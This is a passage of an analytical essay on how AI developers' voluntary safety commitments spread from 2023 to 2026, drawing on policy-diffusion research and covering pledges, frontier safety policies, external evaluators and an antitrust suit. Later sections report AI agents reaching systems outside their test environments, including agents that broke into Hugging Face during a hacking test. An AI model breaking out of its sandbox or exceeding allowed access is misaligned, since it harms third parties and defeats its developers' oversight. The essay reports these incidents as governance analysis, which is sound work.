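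A fading link between circumstances and adoption is therefore weak evidence of deference on its own. The last row of the table suggests also checking whether the overall hazard, the rate of adoption among cities that haven't yet adopted, rises or falls. If cities differ in readiness but don't influence one another, the hazard falls because the readiest cities adopt first. If it rises while the remaining cities have less and less need, something must be pushing them to adopt, and earlier adoptions are one possible cause.

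Adoption of many policies does speed up. Shipan and Volden found that antismoking laws were less likely in the early and late years than their equation would otherwise predict, and more likely in the middle. *Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) describes this S-shaped growth as typical of US state policies. The pattern counts against the idea that adopters differ only in need. But a worsening problem or a widely reported scandal would also speed up adoption, so the S-shape can't show that adopters were watching one another.

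Connor and Clauset also cast some doubt on how much it matters who adopts a policy first. They collected 170 policies that began in the states, 81 of which later became national through Congress, the courts or the president. They tried to predict which ones would become national from the type of policy, its period and traits of its early adopters, such as wealth, ideology and whether they included well-known pioneers like California and New York. Their main model was right 57% of the time, while always guessing that a policy would not become national would have been right 52% of the time. The number of states that had adopted a policy predicted reasonably well when it would become national.

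This is some evidence against the idea that a prestigious early adopter causes everyone else to adopt. It isn't strong evidence, because a federal court that strikes down a ban on same-sex marriage isn't following California the way another state might. The model also ignored each state's location, so it would have missed a leader that influenced only its own region.

### Whether late adopters deliver less

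A late adopter might need a policy less and still carry it out faithfully. If late adopters also do less of what they promised, it is less likely that they all thought the policy through before adopting it.

The clearest evidence comes from US electric utilities. In *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality*, Delmas and Montes-Sancho (2010) studied Climate Challenge, a programme in which utilities made voluntary agreements with the Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions. Participants as a group cut their emissions no more than non-participants did, but early joiners cut theirs more than late joiners, whose participation Delmas and Montes-Sancho consider largely symbolic.

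The explanation based on need applies here too. A utility with few cheap ways to cut emissions has less reason to join early and makes smaller cuts after joining. Late joiners may also have had less time to cut emissions before anyone measured the results. To rule out these explanations, a researcher would have to compare each utility's results with its own promises as well as with other utilities' results.

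The early joiners faced more political pressure than the late ones and had closer ties to the industry's trade association, so joining early wasn't a sign of independence. They may have delivered more because regulators were watching them. Similarly, the first companies to sign AI commitments may have done so because governments approached them first, rather than because they reached their own judgment.

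Some codes do little to improve their members' conduct, regardless of when the members join. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined Responsible Care, a code of environmental and safety practice that the trade association of US chemical manufacturers introduced after the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India. The association required its members to adopt the code, so many companies did so together, much as at Seoul. King and Lenox compared the pollution records of members and non-members over several years. Members did not improve faster than non-members, and there was some evidence that they improved more slowly.

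King and Lenox blame the lack of explicit sanctions, which let companies benefit from the code's reputation without meeting its requirements. Companies with worse records may also have had more reason to want that reputation, in which case members and non-members were not fully comparable to begin with. Either way, a chemical company that took membership as a sign of the safest plants would have been misled.

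## The order in which developers made safety commitments

AI developers have left a much shorter record than US states or chemical manufacturers. It starts in July 2023, covers a few dozen companies, and consists largely of groups of companies signing on the same day at a government's invitation. The table lists the main commitments up to December 2026. It leaves out the Chinese industry's own commitments and the Paris call, which governments also backed.

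| Text | Date | Adopters | Convener | Notable absences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, first round | July 2023 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | White House | Every developer based outside the US |
| White House commitments, second round | September 2023 | Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI, Stability AI | White House | Apple, xAI |
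| Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Anthropic | None | – |
| Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | OpenAI | None | – |
| Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Google DeepMind | None | – |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments (Seoul) | May 2024 | Sixteen developers, and four more later | UK and South Korea | Apple, Adobe, Palantir, Salesforce |
| White House commitments, third round | July 2024 | Apple | White House | xAI |
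| Nine more frontier safety policies | Mid-2024 to 2025 | Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Nvidia | None, but the Seoul text set a deadline | Eight Seoul signatories |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Summer 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and others; xAI in part | European Commission | Meta, which refused |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | 29 September 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | White House | Microsoft and Amazon |
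| Dumfries House Principles | 4 December 2026 | Unclear; at least six developers took part | King Charles III | Unclear |

The last column needs some caution because conveners rarely publish their invitation lists. A company missing from a text may have refused to sign it, ignored it or never seen it.

### Three rounds at the White House

Seven companies made the White House commitments in July 2023, and eight more followed in September. The second group had two months to see who had already committed, so judging by the dates alone, this could be a small cascade, in which some companies committed because others had.

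The July and September signatories agreed to slightly different terms. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* that the July text covered only models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4. The September text covered any model more powerful than its own developer's best. Few of the September companies were likely to build the strongest model in the world, so the July wording would have committed most of them to almost nothing. The September wording gave them obligations for their own next model. They may well have noticed who had signed in July, but they still had to judge a text that would bind them more than the original would have.

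The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announced on 26 July 2024 that Apple had joined the commitments, a year after the first round. Apple had just introduced Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features, and until then had no major generative product for the commitments to cover. Its product plans are enough to explain the delay, so its last place in a ranking by date need not mean that it was following other companies.

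### What early and late signatories disclosed

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the companies had kept their commitments. They broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and scored all sixteen signatories on each. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had met the indicator. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on about three-quarters of them. The whole team settled the rest.

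The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. The July 2023 group averaged 69.0% and the September group 44.6%, a difference of about seven of the thirty indicators.

The first of these averages matches the individual scores in the paper, but the second, the September average of 44.6%, does not. The paper lists Adobe's score as 36.7%, which would make the September average 42.9%. A score of 50% would fit the reported September average, the overall average and Adobe's rank in the paper, so 36.7% is almost certainly a misprint and 44.6% is correct.

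Late signatories did less, or at least disclosed less, as one would expect if they had signed out of deference without thinking much about the text. The early group's two-month head start probably does not explain the difference, since both groups had more than fifteen months before the scoring. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the commitments suited the first group's business practices better, and their data support this. The six highest scorers all signed in the first round, and they are the six companies that then belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers.

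| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Signed July 2023, Forum members | 6 | 74.4% |
| Signed July 2023, not a member | 1 (Inflection) | 36.7% |
| Signed September 2023, not members | 8 | 44.6% |
| Signed July 2024, not a member | 1 (Apple) | 13.3% |

Inflection is the only early signatory outside the Forum, and no late signatory belonged to the Forum, so only Inflection can help separate the effect of signing early from the effect of being a leading developer. It scored below the average for the September group, which gives no sign that signing early made a difference by itself. But one company is weak evidence, especially this one, because Microsoft hired away its founders and most of its staff in early 2024.

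The scoring also depends on what kind of business a company runs. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and some signatories barely develop models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got the point for sharing information with the government, through agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, which had an obvious reason to seek out the developers of the strongest models. Seven companies got a point for taking part in a forum that shares information about risks, largely because they belonged to the Frontier Model Forum.

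Under the rubric, companies that made no audio or image models generally met by default the four indicators on labelling such content, which were worth 13 percentage points. Without those points, some of the low scorers would have scored even lower.

A company's size probably affects its score too, because the scores measure disclosure. Apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they were doing, and a large developer with a policy team will usually publish more than a small one that takes the same precautions. The scores also give a company such as OpenAI the same credit for a safety test it would have run anyway as for one it introduced because of the commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report which of their actions are new.

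Early joiners of the Climate Challenge programme for electric utilities also delivered more than late ones. In both cases, the first organisations to join already differed from the rest before joining. If the White House approached the leading developers first, as seems likely, a similar gap between early and late joiners would have appeared even if the companies had ignored one another.

### The first policies

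METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023, according to its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Anthropic published the first one that September. OpenAI followed in December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. No government wrote a text for them to sign, and each later company could read the earlier policies in full before publishing its own. Of the entries in the table, these three come closest to the uncoordinated sequence that political scientists call diffusion.

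Government summits may also have influenced when developers made commitments. Before the Bletchley summit in November 2023, the UK government asked leading developers to set out their safety policies. OpenAI announced in late October, a few days before the summit, that it was working on a policy for catastrophic risks. Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul signing. The timing is equally consistent with the companies having read Anthropic's policy and wanted their own, and with their wanting something to show at a summit.

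METR's role raises Galton's objection again. If OpenAI and Google DeepMind took the idea from METR's work, or from the same conversations among safety researchers that produced it, the three policies have a common source, and neither company needed to learn from Anthropic's decision.

Magic, a start-up that builds AI for writing software, may be a better example of a developer following others. It published its AGI Readiness Policy in July 2024, two months after the Seoul summit. Magic was not among the sixteen companies that made commitments there, so the Seoul deadline is less likely to be the reason for its policy than for theirs. It could have been responding to Anthropic's policy, the Seoul list, METR's research or its investors.

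### What the Seoul deadline did

Nine of the sixteen companies that signed at Seoul had already made the White House commitments, including all seven from the first round. Of the eight companies in the September round, only Cohere and IBM signed at Seoul, and Nvidia joined later. Adobe, Palantir and Salesforce made general promises about AI but never joined a pledge about severe risks from the most capable models, presumably because they don't make such models.

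Four companies joined the original sixteen. Comparing METR's lists with the original names shows that they were Magic, Nvidia and two Chinese developers, 01.AI and MiniMax.

The signatories had promised to publish a framework by the French summit, which opened on 10 February 2025. Three of the original sixteen had one when they signed. The table shows when the other thirteen published theirs.

| Period | Original signatories without a framework at the start | Published during the period |
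|---|---|---|
| Seoul to the end of January 2025 | 13 | 1 (Naver) |
| February 2025 | 12 | 6 (Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI) |
| March to December 2025 | 6 | 0 |

A company without a framework had about a one in thirteen chance of publishing one during the first eight months and a one in two chance in February. If companies had been responding mainly to the growing number of publishers, the chance should have stayed high after February, when ten of the original sixteen had a policy. Instead, nobody published after February, as one would expect if they were responding to the deadline.

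This isn't conclusive, because the six remaining companies may have been the least willing from the start, and too reluctant for even strong influence from the others to move them. A deadline is also a better explanation of when a company publishes than of whether it does. Of the twelve companies that had signed the same promise, only six more or less met this deadline, and the rest ignored it.

The February policies also came out too close together for the companies to have learned much from one another. Writing and approving such a policy takes a company weeks or months. When Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were writing theirs, they could read five published policies, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic and Naver. If they deferred to any published policy, it was almost certainly one of those five. A researcher who treats Amazon as the tenth adopter, with nine earlier ones to learn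 from, would therefore overestimate how many policies Amazon could have read.

The number of developers that have published a safety policy depends on what counts as publishing. An early copy of *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list on METR's website, describes xAI's policy as a draft and shows none for Nvidia. By December 2025 xAI had replaced its draft and Nvidia had published a policy, and METR counted twelve policies among the twenty signatories. A later copy of the list names six signatories with no framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. METR lists IBM and Samsung separately, because IBM had only summarised its existing practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on its devices. Including these two would bring the total to fourteen.

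Later policies tend to include fewer of the nine elements METR checks for, such as thresholds for dangerous capabilities, security for model weights, and conditions for halting development. The first three policies contain all nine. The later nine policies contain about seven on average, and Cohere's contains the fewest, at four. But METR first drew up its list in August 2024, apparently by comparing three policies, so the earliest policies were bound to contain most of the elements. Three of the later policies, which Meta, G42 and Microsoft published in February 2025, also contain all nine.

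Since January 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The count of voluntary publishers mostly ends at that date, because the law is enough to explain why a developer it covers would publish its first policy afterward.

### Company by company in Europe

The EU code of practice is the only joint text in the table for which companies announced their decisions one at a time. The European Commission published it on 10 July 2025, three weeks before the AI Act's duties on developers of general-purpose models took effect. OpenAI and Mistral said within days that they would sign. On 18 July Meta said it would not, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. Anthropic and Google then said they would sign, and xAI agreed to the chapter on safety and security but not to those on transparency and copyright.

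Anthropic and Google signed the code even though Meta, a major rival, had publicly refused. They may have judged the code for themselves, or they may have learned little from Meta's refusal about the code's merits as safety policy, since Meta's stated objections were legal. They also had a practical reason to sign. The Act's duties apply to every developer that offers such a model in the EU, and signing the code gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies. A company that refuses must still comply and find another way to prove it.

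xAI's partial signature reveals more about what a company believes than any other decision on the list. If a company can only accept or reject all the chapters together, it has to reject a safety chapter it likes to avoid a copyright chapter it dislikes, and outsiders can't tell which one it objected to. Because xAI could choose among three chapters, its signature showed that its objections lay outside the safety chapter. In the cascade model, finer choices likewise reveal more about what each adopter believes.

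The chapter it accepted is fairly demanding. Signatories must define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. A company that had published a detailed framework in February would have had much of this ready. Meta had published one and still refused to sign, so its refusal is weak evidence that it objected to setting thresholds.

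### Six signatures in Washington

On 29 September 2026, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* summarises it as four layers of control. A company should monitor what its models can do and whether they hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team should check that this monitoring works, an external auditor should check it again, and an independent board committee should oversee all of this. The Accord is voluntary, though President Trump called it "morally binding".

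The companies later agreed to some dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which covers a meeting on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will put its internal controls in place. Minimum standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have had a board committee meet by then. Nobody has said what happens to a company that misses a date. If the Seoul deadline is any guide, some of the six will act at the last moment, and any that miss the January date may not act for a long time afterwards.

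All six signatories had already joined the Seoul commitments and published a safety policy. Microsoft and Amazon had also done both. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, attended the White House meeting but did not sign, despite the six other signatures and the president's presence. Their absence from the accord is harder to explain than that of AMD and Palantir, whose executives also attended without signing, because those companies are not known for building frontier models.

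Recent accidents may have done more than any earlier signature to make developers willing to sign the Accord. Three of the six signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had disclosed incidents in which their models reached systems outside their test environments. The Accord's clause on unintended hacking directly addresses such incidents. They were a shock to all the developers, and they also made public what these three had known privately about their own models. The incidents gave the three companies a good reason to want such an agreement, independent of who else had signed one.

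Signing might also help companies avoid stricter rules. Trump had resisted calls for new regulation and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. The Accord says its measures might one day become law, but until then signatories can cite it whenever a legislator proposes something stronger.

### Whether anyone signed at Dumfries House

The Dumfries House Principles are harder to classify. King Charles invited AI leaders to a meeting in Scotland in September 2026, and the Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that hosts policy conferences, ran confidential discussions afterwards. The foundation published ten principles on 4 December, the day of a reception at Buckingham Palace. They include making AI safe, honest and transparent by design, and keeping humans in control.

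Reports differ on the companies' role in the principles that Ditchley published. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, cites the BBC for a list of "signatories" that includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft. Two other accounts describe looser involvement. Khaleej Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) says the principles were "developed with" several of the same companies, and Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* says their representatives were "on hand" at publication. IT-Online's launch report (2026) quotes Ditchley's director and a supportive George Osborne, who runs OpenAI's work with governments, but names no signatories.

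The organiser would surely have publicised signatures from the world's leading AI developers if it had collected them. The safest reading is that the companies helped write the principles and let their names be used, but that a formal signature is unproven. LaCasse also notes that it is unclear whether the principles are binding. Companies that took part should therefore not count as adopters in the same sense as those that signed the Accord, unless a signed copy is found.

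Amazon and Microsoft sent executives to the palace, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026), although they had not signed in Washington two months earlier. Meta and xAI had signed in Washington, but neither is among the six companies The National names at the reception. The two texts attracted overlapping groups, and the differences probably have more to do with the host and the subject than with who had joined before. If companies were being drawn into one growing list, each new text should attract most of those that had joined the last one.

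Sending a representative to Buckingham Palace also requires little from a company. The principles do not aim to shape regulation, and Anthropic sent its regional policy lead. A researcher at the University of Surrey told the Associated Press that there is a certain cachet in coming to the palace. That is a reason to attend even for a company with no opinion about the ten principles.

### Who takes the credit

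Developers have made their own claims about who influenced whom, and Anthropic's is the best known. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes its strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good practice and puts pressure on rivals to match it. As an example, Anthropic has pointed to the frameworks that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published after its own scaling policy.

The order of events supports the claim that Anthropic's public policy influenced other developers. But Anthropic benefits from that account, the idea came from METR's work, and nearby summits could also explain when OpenAI and Google DeepMind acted. The claim is strongest for OpenAI, which announced its plans within about six weeks of Anthropic's publication. It is weaker for Google DeepMind, which took eight months and published in the same week as a summit. For the six companies that published in February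 2025, the deadline better explains the timing. Anthropic's example may still have mattered earlier, if having three working policies helped convince the British and Korean governments that they could ask every company for one. In that case, Anthropic would have influenced the later companies through those governments, even if the companies never considered Anthropic's example themselves.

Meta's role in the Accord is unusual because a developer apparently wrote a text that later carried the White House's name. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, relays reports that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, pitched the idea to Trump at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, and then drafted it. If the reports are right, Meta was in effect the first adopter, although the official record gives all six companies the same date. Meta had refused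 the EU's code because of its legal effects, and the text it reportedly proposed had none. The other five companies signed at the White House with Trump presiding, and they may have known of Zuckerberg's role but cared much more that the president was asking them to sign.

Conveners have the same motive to exaggerate as developers. The Biden White House and the British government both said they had "secured" commitments from companies, and Ditchley's director said that the gathering of AI leaders would have been impossible without the king. Conveners' claims are easier to check, though, because they left records of deadlines and invitations. Most of the signatures in the table came on a date that a government chose. Only four developers, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, produced policies without a convener, a pledge or a law to prompt them. Even so, OpenAI announced its policy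 just before one summit, and Google DeepMind published its policy just before another.

Anthropic could be entirely right about its influence without OpenAI and Google DeepMind having deferred to it. In a race to the top, a rival publishes a policy because customers, staff and regulators have begun to ask why it lacks one, and it may still think Anthropic's policy is badly designed.

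## When developers matched or withdrew commitments in response to rivals

Later changes to a commitment sometimes show what would make a developer give it up, which the adoption date doesn't. A company that weakens its safety policy or repeats a rival's promise usually explains why. Its explanation shows what the commitment depended on, or at least what the company wanted journalists, recruits and legislators to think it depended on.

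### Clauses about careless rivals

OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, adding a clause allowing it to lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the release has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

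Anthropic and Google DeepMind already had similar clauses. A footnote in the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let the company lower its safeguards in much the same circumstances if it also pressed the US government to regulate. In its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind warned that it might adopt its own protocols only if others adopted similar ones. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea, though any company that thought seriously about a careless rival would probably want such a clause.

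The argument for these clauses is that a safeguard achieves less once another developer has left it out. Suppose a criminal needs only one unprotected model to build a weapon. With invented numbers, one such model might create a 10% annual risk of disaster and a second might raise it to 11%, so the second developer's safeguards would prevent only one percentage point. The argument is weaker if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control. If each unprotected developer runs a separate 10% annual risk, two create a combined risk of 19%, so the second developer's safeguards would still prevent nine points.

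A developer can reasonably cite a rival's carelessness as grounds for relaxing protections against misuse, but not protections against loss of control. OpenAI's condition about overall risk, if applied honestly, should stop it from using the clause to relax protections against loss of control.

In Granovetter's threshold model, nobody else drops out when the most reluctant member does. But under these clauses, the least careful developer matters most, because one reckless release could give all the others grounds to loosen their policies. OpenAI has to announce any change it makes under its clause, so outsiders would at least know about it.

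### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy promised that if a model reached a certain capability, the company would put a matching safeguard in place or pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the promise to pause. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This goes further than OpenAI's clause, which applies only after a rival has released something dangerous, because a strong competitor is now enough to keep Anthropic from pausing even if that competitor is careful.

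Two senior people at Anthropic gave different reasons, both reported in Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist, told *TIME* that Anthropic couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", an explicit appeal to payoff interdependence. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. A test that found a danger could force a ruinous slowdown, so the company had a reason to find none. On this account, the pledge could bias the private test results it relied on, and anyone who deferred to Anthropic's reassuring results would have learned less from them than they supposed. Karnofsky doesn't believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls.

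Kaplan's reason is more convenient for Anthropic because it puts the responsibility on other companies. Karnofsky's is a little more believable because it is awkward for Anthropic, although he too was defending the change. Neither man said that Anthropic doubted the pledge because other developers had judged it unwise, so there is no sign that it deferred to their judgment. Concern for its reputation should have discouraged the change, since Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety and was acting alone.

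Gallagher concludes that the policy failed because its requirements applied only to Anthropic. But METR found conditions for halting development in at least five other companies' policies. Anthropic may have doubted that those companies would honour them.

### Whether others loosened theirs

Just before California's Senate Bill 53 took effect, Anthropic also published a separate document to comply with the law. It was much thinner than the voluntary policy and attached no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. Gallagher expected the rest of the industry to follow this example. A list of criticisms in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* calls Anthropic the first company to write such a document, which suggests that others followed, but the list doesn't name any.

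Gallagher does describe lapses at three other developers, all of which came before version 3.0:

- In August 2025 xAI set a limit of 50% on a test of how often a model lies. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit didn't apply to a model for coding.
- In early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a "high" rating for cybersecurity, without clearly meeting the safeguards its framework required at that level. It called the framework's wording ambiguous.
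- On 12 February Google released an upgraded version of Gemini's "Deep Think" mode and at first pointed to safety tests of an older model. It later said that it had run additional ones.

None of these can be a response to a change Anthropic made on 24 February. They also suggest why that change need not have led to a wave of formal withdrawals. A company that interprets its own policy generously does not need to rewrite it, and several policies already had clauses about rivals. If other developers' restraint did depend on Anthropic's, the effect might appear only in how they interpreted their policies, and it would be very hard to date.

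### A promise matched on the same day

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons to slow down: the attack, and the fact that AI had begun to speed up its own development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trained its models.

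Amodei promised that Anthropic would admit evaluators whatever its rivals did, but he left limits on the pace of progress to government-supported coordination among companies.

OpenAI's Sam Altman responded the same day. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* quotes him as saying "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier". He promised evaluators employee-like access at OpenAI too.

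Anthropic named its first partner, the consultancy Accenture, within a week. The company admitted in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. A METR team began work inside Anthropic in October, as the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic, as reported in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, with those at OpenAI.

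| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 15 October 2026 | 16 November 2026 |
| Evaluators | Six METR employees; Accenture and SecureBio also work with the company | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce |
| Access | Tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records for each agreed task; no access to internal Slack messages |
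| Publication | No prior approval; redactions limited to areas such as customer data | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |

The OpenAI projects are short and specific. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months looking for signs that models subvert their developers' controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a project that will spend six weeks assessing the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR's first assessment covers one large training run, a scope that OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but points out that none of the four checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Checking this was the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators.

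Three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired accuse it of retreating. One of them, Tomek Korbak, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The three have a grievance, but the published terms support their accusation. Apollo's team, for example, must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for such work and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

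Neither programme is itself a slowdown. In a separate review that began before the September promise, METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

### Why OpenAI matched it

The Hugging Face attack was a shock to both companies and probably explains why they were ready to promise something that autumn, but it doesn't explain why Altman replied to Amodei's essay in less than a day. The essay came two months after the attack, and Altman's reply mentions Amodei by name. Anthropic also had the basic idea before the attack. The Decoder reported that Amodei had already called for mandatory outside testing in a June essay, when his main evidence was the hacking ability of Anthropic's own model, Claude Mythos Preview.

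Deference to Anthropic also doesn't explain OpenAI's response well, at least on the question of whether the danger was real. The agents were OpenAI's and it had investigated them, so it probably had better private evidence than Anthropic. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for common safety standards days before Amodei's essay, according to Outlook Business. Amodei also cited an OpenAI post as evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, so Anthropic, the earlier adopter, had been learning from OpenAI. OpenAI might still have deferred to Anthropic on the remedy, but it replied the same day, which left little time to consider whether embedded evaluators were the right one.

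Reputation fits OpenAI's response better than payoff interdependence does. Under payoff interdependence, OpenAI's promise should have become easier to keep once Anthropic had kept its own. But METR had been working inside Anthropic for a month by the time OpenAI published its terms, and OpenAI still offered less than Anthropic had. OpenAI's agents had carried out the attack, so silence would have looked terrible, and a promise was enough to avoid that. A company that mainly wants to avoid looking worse than a rival has more reason to make a similar promise than to offer equal terms. However, a sincere promise could have led to the same result if security rules and lawyers limited what OpenAI could offer.

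Amodei's "race to the top" relies partly on competition for staff. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies almost always become much more interested in that practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that candidates may praise a practice to seem a good fit for Anthropic, which would mislead the other companies about how much it matters to recruits.

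The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* offers a less flattering explanation, arguing that leading developers like safety rules because smaller competitors can't afford them. That shared self-interest could also lead OpenAI and Anthropic to take the same position without either deferring to the other. This explanation accounts for support for regulation better than for OpenAI's promise to admit evaluators, which put no burden on anyone else.

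### Two essays on one Monday

With the second part of Amodei's essay, Anthropic announced two more unilateral steps. It would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones. Hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports Anthropic's steps and OpenAI's publication together, and a reader could easily take OpenAI's publication for another quick match.

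OpenAI and a rival both published on 30 November 2026, but OpenAI was probably not responding to the other company. The date was the fourth anniversary of ChatGPT's release, an obvious day for OpenAI to publish something. Its position had also been public for almost four weeks, since Sam Altman wrote in early November that human control should ultimately constrain AI progress.

The essays differ in which commitments depend on what rivals do. Anthropic's delay applied regardless of what others did. OpenAI proposed that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing successive capability thresholds, and it wanted these standards to be shared so that cautious companies wouldn't fall behind. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI also complained that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.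 It said that its pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If sincere, such statements are good evidence that a developer's payoff from a safety commitment depends on what its rivals do, but a company could also use them to make a pause look admirable or to justify not pausing.

OpenAI made one promise that did not depend on what its rivals did. It said it would publish its models' progress on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, even though the information was commercially sensitive, and it has since released data. Rivals can learn much more from those figures than from another statement of concern.

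### When matching a rival might be illegal

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay and Altman's reply, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the former xAI) in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would reduce the value of paid subscriptions. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that the complaint dates most of the coordination to 12 September, when Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly backed Amodei's proposals. The complaint also cites a July statement in which senior employees of several developers described "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

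The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself and, as Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes, that companies may ask the government for regulation. They object to an agreement among the companies, so the case depends on whether the companies acted separately or together. Diffusion researchers ask a similar question when several parties do the same thing.

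The Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that watch one another and independently reach the same decision have not made an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just parallel conduct and a bare claim of conspiracy. Judges look for "plus factors" as evidence of an agreement, such as private communications or conduct that would have hurt each company unless its rivals did the same.

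Two older cases show that similar conduct by competitors may or may not point to an agreement, depending on the details. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors asking them all to impose the same restrictions on other cinemas, and each letter named all eight recipients. The distributors did much of what the chain asked, and the Supreme Court allowed an inference that they had agreed to do so together, although there was no direct evidence that they had discussed it. In *Musical Instruments* (2015), guitar makers adopted similar pricing policies over several years after a dominant retailer pressured each of them. The federal appeals court whose rulings bind the Californian court found this consistent with separate decisions under common pressure.

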